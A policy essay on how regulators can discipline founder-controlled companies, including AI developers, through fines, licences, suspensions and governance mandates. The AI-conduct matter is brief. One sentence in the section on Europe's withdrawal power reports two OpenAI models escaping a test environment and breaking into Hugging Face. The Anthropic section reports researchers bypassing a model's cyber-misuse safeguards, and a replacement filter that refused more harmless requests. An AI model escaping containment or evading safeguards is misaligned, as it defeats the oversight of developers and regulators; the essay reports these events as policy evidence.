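### What founders did when they were personally at risk

The clearest change followed the arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. French police detained him near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation over crimes committed through Telegram and the company's failure to give information to the authorities. They set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. On 23 September, he announced that Telegram would disclose the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response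 to valid legal requests. Telegram had previously said it would do this only for terrorism suspects.

Telegram reports that it fulfilled 14 requests from American authorities for user data in the first nine months of 2024, affecting 108 users, and 900 over the whole year, affecting 2,253 users. The rate rose from fewer than two requests a month to almost 300 a month in the last three months. Some of the rise may have come from police forces that began sending requests once they expected an answer. The figures also measure Telegram's cooperation with the police, not whether crime fell.

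Durov is reportedly Telegram's only owner, so he would bear any fine on the company in full. The wedge between control and ownership therefore cannot explain why his arrest seems to have had such a large effect. The loss of his freedom explains it better. Germany had fined Telegram about €5 million in 2022 without a comparable change, but that fine was too small to show that a very large one would also have failed. The French judges lifted Durov's travel ban in November 2025, while the investigation continued.

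In November 2023, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, agreed to pay a $50 million fine and resigned as chief executive. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to four months. Forbes estimated that he owned about 90% of Binance. If so, his share of the corporate penalty was about $3.9 billion, nearly 80 times his personal fine.

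Binance's reported compliance spending rose from $158 million in 2022 to $213 million in 2023, but Zhao pleaded guilty near the end of 2023, so the increase was probably a response to the investigation or to new rules elsewhere. The company also continued to have serious problems after his plea. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that at least $408 million from Huione, a Cambodian group accused of laundering money, reached Binance accounts between July 2024 and July 2025.

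President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, after Zhao had served his four-month sentence. The pardon may still lead other founders with connections to the White House to expect less punishment. A presidential pardon covers only federal crimes, so it cannot cancel damages owed to private plaintiffs, a conviction under state law or a foreign prosecution.

The French investigation involving Musk is an example of a foreign prosecution that may be hard to enforce. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 over suspected offences that included promoting extremist content and letting Grok make sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, prosecutors announced that investigating judges had taken over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial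 investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, three of his companies and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, under formal investigation. If they did not appear, the judges could issue warrants that would also place them under formal investigation.

*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who leads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for this step in a book due out in September. X made its main changes to Grok in January, before the search and the summons, so there is no good evidence that Musk's personal exposure caused them. Durov was in France when police arrested him, whereas Musk can stay away. A warrant would make travel to the EU riskier for him, but that is a much weaker threat than detention.

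A case that Twitter's former investors brought in San Francisco put much more of Musk's money at risk. In May 2022, after agreeing to buy Twitter for $44 billion, he tweeted that the deal was on hold until he knew how many accounts were fake. The investors accused him of trying to force down the price. On 20 March 2026, a jury found that he had misled them with two tweets, but it rejected two of the four fraud claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Misled Twitter Investors Before 2022 Buyout, Jury Says* (2026). He conceded at the trial that the first tweet "may not be my wisest" (Fortune, 2026).

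In July the judge upheld the verdict on the first tweet but cleared Musk over the second, which had not moved the share price. The investors' lawyer had estimated total damages at about $2.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). In November, Musk asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict. He argued that nothing linked the 9.7% fall in the share price to any falsehood in his tweet, and that the judge should not have allowed a class action, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026).

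If the award survives at $2.5 billion, it will cost Musk about 13 times as much as his share of SpaceX's maximum fine under the EU's 3% cap. He tweeted as Twitter's buyer, not as a director, so the usual arrangements for reimbursing directors probably don't apply. But the award is only about 0.5% of the value of his SpaceX shares at the February 2026 valuation. A 10% cut in Twitter's price would have saved Musk and his co-investors $4.4 billion. If he thought the tweet had a good chance of achieving that, and that investors who sued him would probably lose, damages of this size would not have deterred him.

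One litigator predicted "a real chilling effect" on what executives say during takeovers, according to SFist (2026), but nobody has yet measured one. The victims were investors who could calculate their losses from a share price. People harmed by an AI system would often find it much harder to prove how much they lost and who caused it.

### What banks show about personal risk

Banking offers better statistical evidence, because governments have changed how much bank owners and managers stand to lose. Before the Depression, many American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares. A shareholder with $10,000 of stock at face value could owe another $10,000.

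Most studies find that stricter shareholder liability made banks safer. Benjamin Esty studied banks between 1910 and 1915 and found that those under stricter liability held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add risk when their net worth fell. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 similar banks in neighbouring states during the Depression and found that those with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often. But Haelim Anderson and colleagues compared banks in New York and New Jersey and found no reduction in risk before the Depression. They suggest that depositors who felt better protected watched their banks less closely.

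Double liability is an imperfect model for founders because, like a corporate fine, it falls on shareholders in proportion to their shares and does little about a founder's private reasons for taking the risk. A study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran offers a closer parallel. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by managers who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was rich. Two bankers in the same town could have different amounts at stake for reasons that had little to do with their banks, so the study is unusually good evidence that putting personal wealth at risk affects conduct. However, those bankers could lose most of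 what their families owned, and no proposed AI penalty would do that to Musk or Zuckerberg.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime puts careers at risk as well as money. Since 2016, banks have had to record which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If something goes wrong in that part, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without proving that the manager knew about it. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the regulators, about 95% of respondents said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But respondents had a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer, and the survey had no comparison group.

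Penalties under the regime have been few and small. After a failed computer upgrade locked TSB customers out of their accounts in 2018, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620. The personal fine was less than 0.2% of the corporate one. It may still have damaged his career, but such damage matters much less to a founder with a secure job than to a hired manager.

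### Which AI laws reach the founder?

| Law or bill | Personal penalties for executives |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None; fines fall on the developer or another business |
| EU Digital Services Act | None for executives as such; the Commission treated Musk as part of X's "provider", which is now in dispute in court |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None; fines fall on the developer |
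| UK Online Safety Act | Up to two years in prison for some offences, including failures to give Ofcom information or obey certain child-safety orders |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Temporary ban on managing an essential company, such as a large cloud provider, that ignores regulators' orders |
| Mind Your Own Business Act, a US privacy bill from 2019 | Up to 20 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false privacy report; Congress did not pass it |

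The laws aimed most directly at advanced AI don't threaten executives personally. California came close to adopting a modest form of personal liability in SB 1047, an AI safety bill. An early draft would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month.

The Online Safety Act goes further, but a founder could avoid much of the personal liability it allows. When Ofcom demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer, but the founder can let someone else take that role. Breaches of most of the Act's safety duties lead only to fines on the company. Ofcom can make a person who controls the company jointly liable for those fines, as the Commission did with Musk, but a founder in that position can have the company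 pay.

An AI law could close these gaps by making whoever controls the developer responsible for decisions to release its most capable models. The founder would have to take reasonable steps to ensure the company had done the required tests. Any fine on the founder would be separate from the company's, and no company or insurer could reimburse it. A fine based on the founder's wealth would be harder to dismiss as "worth it". A fine of 1% of a $200 billion fortune would be $2 billion, as much as Zuckerberg would lose if Meta lost $15 billion. But courts might reject so large a fine as disproportionate, and a founder who lived abroad could still be hard to reach.

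## Can a regulator do more by restricting the right to operate?

A prosecutor may be unable to reach a founder who lives abroad, but the founder's products still need users, and a regulator can often block access to them. It can also stop a release, suspend a service, limit a company's growth or revoke its licence. X restricted Grok within days of the first countries blocking it, although no authority had fined X over the images.

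### What a restriction takes away

A founder who is fined loses some money but keeps the gain from the violation and the private benefit. If a regulator stops the activity before it starts, the founder gets neither, regardless of how much equity they hold or whether their motive is profit, fame or a mission. The regulator therefore doesn't need to estimate *b*.

This only works so neatly if the regulator always acts in time. Suppose it stops one violation in three. A founder who loses only the benefits of the violation when caught has no reason not to try. To deter the founder, the regulator also has to suspend something the founder already has. Let *q* be the chance that the regulator steps in, and *X* the founder's own loss, in money and private benefit, when it suspends lawful business too. The threat deters the founder when

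*qX* ≥ (1 − *q*)(α*g* + *b*).

In the earlier example, the violation was worth $63 million in all to the founder with 13% of the equity, so with a one in three chance of suspension, *X* has to be at least $126 million. A suspension that costs the company $200 million in lawful profits costs this founder $26 million. If keeping the product running is also worth $100 million to the founder personally, the threat is just large enough to deter the violation. A fine with the same chance of being paid would have to be about $1.45 billion. The founder's attachment to the product, which makes a fine less effective, makes a suspension a stronger deterrent.

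A suspension also costs a company more the longer it takes to comply, whereas the amount of a fixed fine doesn't depend on how quickly the company fixes the problem.

### Why regulators rarely stop a company

A fine mostly transfers money, but a suspension destroys value because users lose a service and nobody gains what they lose. Mistaken suspensions are therefore expensive. Suppose a one-month hold on a new AI model costs its developer and users $1 billion. If one model in 50 would cause $100 billion of harm, and a review during the hold catches half of those, the hold prevents an average of $1 billion of harm per model and breaks even. If one model in 500 is that dangerous, the hold costs ten times what it saves.

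Officials who can switch off a product can also use that power for other purposes, such as punishing a company that criticises the government or helping a rival. Companies also may not believe the threat, because a regulator is less likely to switch off a product the more people depend on it. A suspension that would cost a company $10 billion but has a 1% chance of happening has the same expected cost as a $300 million fine with a one in three chance.

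### Brazil's suspension of X

In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block certain accounts, mainly those of influencers and politicians allied with the former president Jair Bolsonaro (Global Voices, *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down*, 2024). X refused, and fines accumulated. In mid-August it closed its Brazilian office over what it called "censorship orders" (CNN, 2024), and it named no one to take legal responsibility for the company there.

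| Date in 2024 | What the court did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Continued to fine X for disobeying its orders | Closed its Brazilian office |
| 30 August | Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended X until it obeyed the orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative | Still refused |
| About the same time | Froze the accounts of X and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service | Still refused |
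| 11 September | Took R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) from the frozen accounts and released the rest | Still refused |
| Late September | Kept the suspension in place | Named a representative and blocked the accounts |
| 4 October | Found that X had paid into the wrong bank account | Sent about R$28.6 million ($5.2 million) in fines |
| 8 October | Lifted the suspension | Returned after 39 days |

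The dates and terms of the suspension come from PPC Land (2024), and those of the September seizure come from JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). X's final payment appears to cover the same R$18.35 million plus later fines. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2024), X disputed the court's claim that it had paid into the wrong bank.

The sequence suggests that the suspension mattered more than the fines. X responded to the first fines by leaving the country. It still didn't comply when the court took the money on 11 September, so even a fine the state was certain to collect was not enough. It complied only after several weeks without its Brazilian users.

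But those fines totalled only about $3.3 million, less than half a day of X's worldwide revenue, so Brazil never tested whether a large fine would have worked. The court also used other threats at the same time. When some Brazilians regained access to X in mid-September, Moraes imposed a new fine of R$5 million (about $900,000) a day for evading the suspension. X could end that fine by going offline again, without blocking any accounts, but it did make resisting more expensive.

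The freeze on Starlink's accounts put pressure on a second company. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers, but gave in within days when it risked losing its Brazilian licence. X and SpaceX were separate companies at the time, so SpaceX's other investors bore part of a penalty for something X had done. Now that SpaceX owns X, a court would find it easier to justify such a freeze.

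Lost revenue alone probably doesn't explain X's retreat. If Brazil brought in 3% of X's revenue, 39 days offline cost it about $9 million, less than twice the fines. A longer suspension would have cost more, and many users had already moved to Bluesky and Meta's Threads. Musk may also have valued X's influence in Brazil for its own sake, and a suspension, unlike a fine, takes that influence away.

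The suspension also hurt X's users in Brazil, who numbered between 20 and 40 million according to estimates cited by DW. Moraes threatened anyone who got around the block with fines of R$50,000 a day. A single judge made the first decision, in a dispute about political speech shortly before local elections. People who think the underlying orders were wrong are unlikely to find the suspension's effectiveness reassuring.

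### Is the founder fit to hold a licence?

Gambling regulators go further than Brazil's court did, because they judge people as well as conduct. Under a suitability test, a casino company can lose its licence if the people who control it are unfit. Steve Wynn was the founder, chairman and chief executive of Wynn Resorts and owned about 12% of it. In January 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* published allegations of sexual misconduct against him, which he denied. He resigned the next month and sold all his shares in March for about $2.1 billion.

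Regulators then investigated the company and found that Wynn and other executives had failed to disclose a 2005 settlement of $7.5 million with a woman who said Wynn had forced her to have sex, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Wynn Resorts fined $35M in Massachusetts*. Nevada fined Wynn Resorts $20 million in February 2019, and Massachusetts fined it $35 million in April. Each was the largest fine by an American casino regulator at the time (IAGR's *RECORD FINE IMPOSED ON WYNN RESORTS BY MASSACHUSETTS REGULATOR* (2019)). In 2023, Wynn agreed to pay Nevada $10 million and stay out of its gambling industry.

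The larger fine was only 1.3% of the cost of the $2.6 billion resort the company was about to open near Boston. The resort's licence gave the regulator much more power. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts* (2019) blamed the culture of a "founder-led organization" for the special treatment of its chief executive. The commission made the company pay for an independent monitor and keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate for at least 15 years. It also fined Wynn's successor, Matthew Maddox, $500,000, but WGBH (2019) reported that Wynn Resorts paid that fine as well as its own.

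The commission let the company keep its licence because it lacked substantial evidence that the company was unsuitable. Revoking the licence would also have been very disruptive, since the resort was hiring staff and taking reservations for June.

It is hard to know how much the licences contributed to Wynn's departure. He left before any regulator had ruled on his fitness, and the publicity might have forced him out even if the company had needed no licence. But Wynn Resorts could not easily have reassured its regulators while keeping him.

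SpaceX could not remove Musk, its founder, to save a licence, because only he has the power to do so. A regulator that found him unfit would have to persuade him to sell or give up his votes. It would have a lot of leverage, because losing a licence that covered only xAI, which was worth $250 billion at the merger, could cost Musk up to about $100 billion. The size of that loss is also the best reason to doubt that any regulator would revoke the licence.

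### SpaceX and its launch licences

Musk already runs a company that needs permission for its most important work. Companies cannot legally launch rockets from the United States without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can also fine them. Its fines on SpaceX have been very small:

- In February 2023 the agency proposed $175,000 because SpaceX had not submitted data on possible collisions in orbit before a launch the previous August (FAA (2023)).
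- In September 2024 it proposed $633,009 for two launches in 2023 (FAA (2024)). SpaceX had asked to change its communications plan for one and to use a new fuel depot for the other, but launched before the agency approved either request.

The second amount equaled about 26 minutes of SpaceX's 2024 revenue. Einhorn (2024) reports in *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for ‘regulatory overreach’* that Musk called it "More lawfare".

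The power to withhold a licence matters far more to SpaceX than fines do. Its Starship rocket exploded on its first full flight in April 2023, after the launch wrecked the pad and scattered debris. The FAA's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, and SpaceX had to carry out the ones that affected public safety before it could fly again. The second flight came almost seven months after the first. Musk had expected to spend about $2 billion on Starship that year. Even if a delay wasted only a tenth of that spending, each month would have cost $17 million, about 26 times the fine proposed in 2024.

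In 2024 SpaceX complained that its fifth Starship had been ready since early August but might have to wait until late November for a licence. It attacked the FAA in public, but it waited, and launched the day after the agency gave its approval in October. Under the same founder, SpaceX had earlier used a fuel depot without approval when it expected only a small fine. However, launching without any licence would also have been a much more serious offence, so the two cases differ in more than the expected penalty.

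Requiring a licence doesn't guarantee that a company will obey the regulator. In December 2020, SpaceX launched a Starship prototype after the FAA had refused to waive a safety limit. The agency did not fine the company, but it delayed the next test until SpaceX had investigated what went wrong.

The government would find it very hard to ground SpaceX completely, because NASA and the Pentagon rely on its rockets. A threat to hold back one experimental rocket is more believable. An AI regulator could similarly hold back a new model and leave the existing ones in use.

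### What a growth cap did to Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve limited the growth of Wells Fargo, an American bank with no controlling shareholder, after its staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016, according to *Learning from the Past, Transforming for the Future* (2021). In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered it to grow no larger than its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors that year.

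Wells Fargo first expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*), and expected to meet the conditions by the end of that year. The cap lasted more than seven years. By August 2020 it had cost the bank about $4 billion in missed profits, more than 20 times the 2016 penalties, according to an estimate reported by Banking Dive. The estimate assumes the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest of the industry. Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, other large banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% (*Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025)).

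The cap also hurt customers by limiting the bank's ability to lend to them during the pandemic, as InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reported. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed the cap for loans to small businesses.

Despite these losses, the bank was very slow to comply. Regulators fined it another $250 million in September 2021 over its mortgage business, and in December 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the consumer finance regulator (American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*). The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

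The Wells Fargo case suggests that founder control isn't the only reason companies are slow to fix problems. Shareholders could replace the bank's managers, and it changed its chief executive in 2019, yet the problems took most of a decade to fix. A large bank may be unable to rebuild its controls quickly, even if its managers want to. A controlling founder might move faster under a similar cap, but only after deciding that growth was worth making the required changes.

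### Washington withdraws two AI models

The first large restriction on a frontier AI model applied to a company that no founder controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the models, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

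Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the method exposed only routine abilities, and that several less capable models could do the same things. If Sacks is right, a restriction worked after a request had failed, though Anthropic's account implies that the government shut down a product worldwide over a minor problem.

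Anthropic responded quickly, training a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, faster reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

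Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government struggled to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Substitutes make the threat of a suspension more believable because users are less affected, and they make a suspension worse for the developer because its customers can leave. But they also reduce the safety benefit, since criminals can switch models too.

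The government's legal authority was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries such as Russia and China, yet its order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone send a prompt to a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the model's code or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

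The political background makes the order look worse. The Pentagon was already trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. This does not prove that the motive was political, but the government had published no standard against which anyone could check the decision.

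The threat soon influenced another developer. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the government reportedly approved a wide launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for testing advanced models before release, but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

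The framework may also not cover the two developers whose founders are hardest to discipline. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit their models. The testing applies only to closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, so Musk and Zuckerberg could avoid it by staying slightly behind the leaders or by publishing their models' weights.

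### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU has a clearer legal basis. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate". If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission may also request measures to reduce that risk. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments.

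The power is limited because the Act enforces these requests with the same capped fines as its other duties for general-purpose models. Ignoring one could cost Meta about $6 billion and SpaceX about $465 million. A founder who thought keeping the model on the market was worth more than the fine could refuse and pay. When the same company builds both a chatbot and its model, as with Grok, the AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority. These can include, when nothing else works, restricting access to an online service that poses a serious risk.

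The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that it had used them to restrict a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories in October as the first test of the rules.

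The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. A regulator that finds out after the event can only withdraw a model, not prevent its release.

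### What could a licence require?

A licence for AI developers could combine several of these powers. It could apply to every company whose models exceed a certain level of capability, with extra conditions for companies whose founders cannot be removed.

| Possible condition | Closest case | Result there | Main problem for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before releasing a much more capable model | SpaceX's launch licences | SpaceX waited for permission and made safety changes | Nobody yet has tests as reliable as those for rockets |
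| No larger models until the company fixes a safety failure | Wells Fargo's asset cap | Existing services continued, but compliance took seven years | A long freeze could put the developer out of the race |
| Controlling shareholders must pass a suitability test | Wynn Resorts | The founder left and sold his shares | No one else can make Musk or Zuckerberg leave |
| A local representative and assets that courts can seize | X in Brazil | The court collected its fines | X still refused to comply until the suspension hurt it |
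| Published standards, written reasons and a fast appeal | Anthropic's models | The order had none of these | An emergency may leave little time for them |

Approval before release looks like the most promising of these conditions. It applies when the founder most wants something from the regulator, and it doesn't require anyone to prove what the founder knew. The regulator would need deadlines, though, or a slow review could keep a safe model off the market for months. It would also need many more evaluators than the AI Office has.

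A growth cap would be better for a developer that has already broken the rules. The regulator could leave existing models online but bar the company from training a larger one until outside reviewers had checked its safety procedures. A cap that lasted seven years, as Wells Fargo's did, would be ruinous in AI, where a model can be out of date within months. The cap would therefore need conditions that a company could meet quickly, and that were much more specific than the order for Wells Fargo to improve its governance.

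A suitability test is harder to recommend. Casino regulators look for fairly concrete faults, such as hidden settlements or links to organised crime. Deciding whether someone is fit to build a powerful AI system would involve far more judgement, and a government could easily reject a founder for political reasons. A narrower test would consider only specific conduct, such as lying to a regulator or ignoring a suspension. It would also need a lighter penalty than revoking the licence, such as barring the founder from decisions about releases.

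Any such licence in the United States would need a clear basis in law. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and the procedure if the government wants the power to switch models on and off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism, days before the order against his company. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that a licence for model weights should come with free-speech protections, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

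A regulator that wants to stop a founder from releasing a model's weights also has to act before the release. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, so a later order to withdraw it achieves very little. Meta, for example, has published the weights of many of its models.

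## Can changes to a company's governance make it answer to penalties?

When Massachusetts let Wynn Resorts keep its casino licence, it required the company to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. This was a governance mandate, a legal requirement to change who decides inside a company. Such mandates can make fines more effective by giving someone else the power to refuse the founder, or by narrowing the wedge so that the founder bears more of each fine.

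In the earlier example, a violation earned the company $100 million and gave a founder with 13% of the equity a private benefit worth another $50 million, so deterring it took an expected fine of $485 million. If directors who cared only about profit made the decision, $100 million would be enough, because the founder's private benefit would no longer count. If the founder still decided but held 25% of the equity, the expected fine would need to be $300 million. Neither change reduces the company's own gain, so an expected fine below $100 million would still not deter the violation.

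### Facebook's privacy committee

Along with its $5 billion penalty, the FTC changed how Facebook makes decisions about privacy. The FTC announced that this would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over them. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains four main requirements:

- A privacy committee of independent directors meets at least four times a year. Managers brief it every quarter, and it also meets the outside assessor without them.
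- Removing a committee member for privacy work done in good faith takes two-thirds of all shareholder votes.
- An outside assessor reviews the privacy programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on managers' assurances. The FTC has to approve the choice of assessor, and Facebook needs the committee's consent to dismiss one.
- The chief executive and a compliance officer certify every quarter that the programme complies.

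The two-thirds rule limits Zuckerberg, who holds 60.8% of the votes and would need about 15% of the remaining votes to reach the threshold. But the rule covers only removal, and he has enough votes to elect someone else at the next annual meeting. A second committee of independent directors has to recommend anyone the board nominates, but its members also owe their seats to his votes. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that, for this reason, Commissioner Chopra doubted the privacy committee would restrain Zuckerberg.

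The committee's powers are also narrow. It can block the dismissal of the assessor or a compliance officer, but the order gives it no power to stop a product. The order leaves directors' legal duties unchanged, so members who fail to supervise the company face no new liability.

The certifications put Zuckerberg at some personal risk. Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* reports that the FTC warned that false ones could lead to civil and criminal penalties. But he may rely on his own knowledge, certifications from his staff and summaries of their reports, so he has probably done nothing wrong if his staff mislead him.

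The outside assessor has been the most useful part of the order so far. *Monitoring Facebook* (Sale, 2023) discusses such monitors as a form of outside governance for a company whose board lacked internal controls. Experience under the 2012 order was discouraging. Chopra noted that Facebook had committed serious violations while PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing it. The new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, was more critical. In its first report, in July 2021, Protiviti found that the programme's main elements were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*.

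That report did not automatically trigger a sanction. The FTC took almost two years to propose new restrictions, and Meta was still fighting them in court in April 2026. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) objects that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement. Meta (2024) later told the FTC that it had dealt with all the findings and that the 2023 assessment had supported the programme's design. Meta's account is plausible, because a new programme is likely to have gaps, but the public versions of the documents hide most of the details.

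The FTC's proposal to block new products until the assessor found no material weaknesses would let the assessor stop Zuckerberg from releasing a product, including an AI product. The existing order requires Meta to carry out a privacy review of each new product, but Meta can go ahead whatever the review finds. The Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, argued that this requirement applies to Meta's decision to use people's conversations with its chatbot to target ads.

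There is no public sign that the committee has ever stopped something Zuckerberg wanted. It may have persuaded him in private, but nobody outside the company can tell.

### Musk's posts and Tesla's board

The SEC had tried a similar remedy a year earlier, after Musk's tweet about buying out Tesla's shareholders. Musk and Tesla settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and each agreed to pay $20 million to harmed investors, according to the SEC (2018). The settlement also barred Musk from the chair for three years and required Tesla to appoint two new independent directors and create a committee of independent directors to oversee his communications with investors. Under the policy that followed, Musk needed approval before posting anything that might be important to investors.

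Tesla should have been an easier case than Meta or SpaceX. Its shares carry one vote each, and Musk held only about a fifth of them, so the other shareholders could have outvoted him.

The dispute over compliance began within months. In February 2019 Musk tweeted that Tesla would make about 500,000 cars that year, and corrected himself hours later. The SEC asked a court to hold him in contempt and said he had not sought approval for a single tweet about Tesla since the policy began. The judge told the two sides to negotiate. In April they agreed on a list of topics that needed a lawyer's approval, including production figures and Tesla's finances.

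*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the SEC had written to Tesla about two more of Musk's tweets. The first, in 2019, was about solar roof production. In the second, in May 2020, Musk called Tesla's share price too high, and the shares fell about 10% that day. Tesla's lawyers replied that neither tweet had needed approval. The SEC told Tesla it had "abdicated the duties required of it", but did not go back to court over either tweet.

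Musk then tried to end the arrangement, arguing that the SEC was using it to harass him and restrict his speech. A federal judge refused in April 2022, an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024. The settlement stayed in force, but no court held Musk in contempt for breaking it.

A Delaware court was more critical of the board. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package, worth about $56 billion, after finding that he had controlled the negotiations over it. She criticised Robyn Denholm, who had replaced Musk as chair, for a "lackadaisical approach to her oversight obligations" and noted that Denholm had earned most of her wealth as a Tesla director. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 because it considered cancellation too extreme a remedy.

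Musk's next dispute with the SEC suggests that the earlier settlement did not make him much more careful. The SEC accused him of disclosing his Twitter stake too late in 2022, which let him keep buying shares cheaply. In July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 million settlement of that case, 1% of the $150 million in alleged harm to investors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*). If the SEC's figure is right, Musk saved far more by disclosing late than he paid in the settlement.

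The settlement had a lasting effect on who chaired Tesla but much less effect on what Musk posted, probably because the people reviewing his posts worked for a company he ran.

### OpenAI's safety committee

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained stronger safety oversight at OpenAI. They had authority over its 2025 restructuring because the company's parent is a charity. On 28 October 2025, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several conditions. The directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

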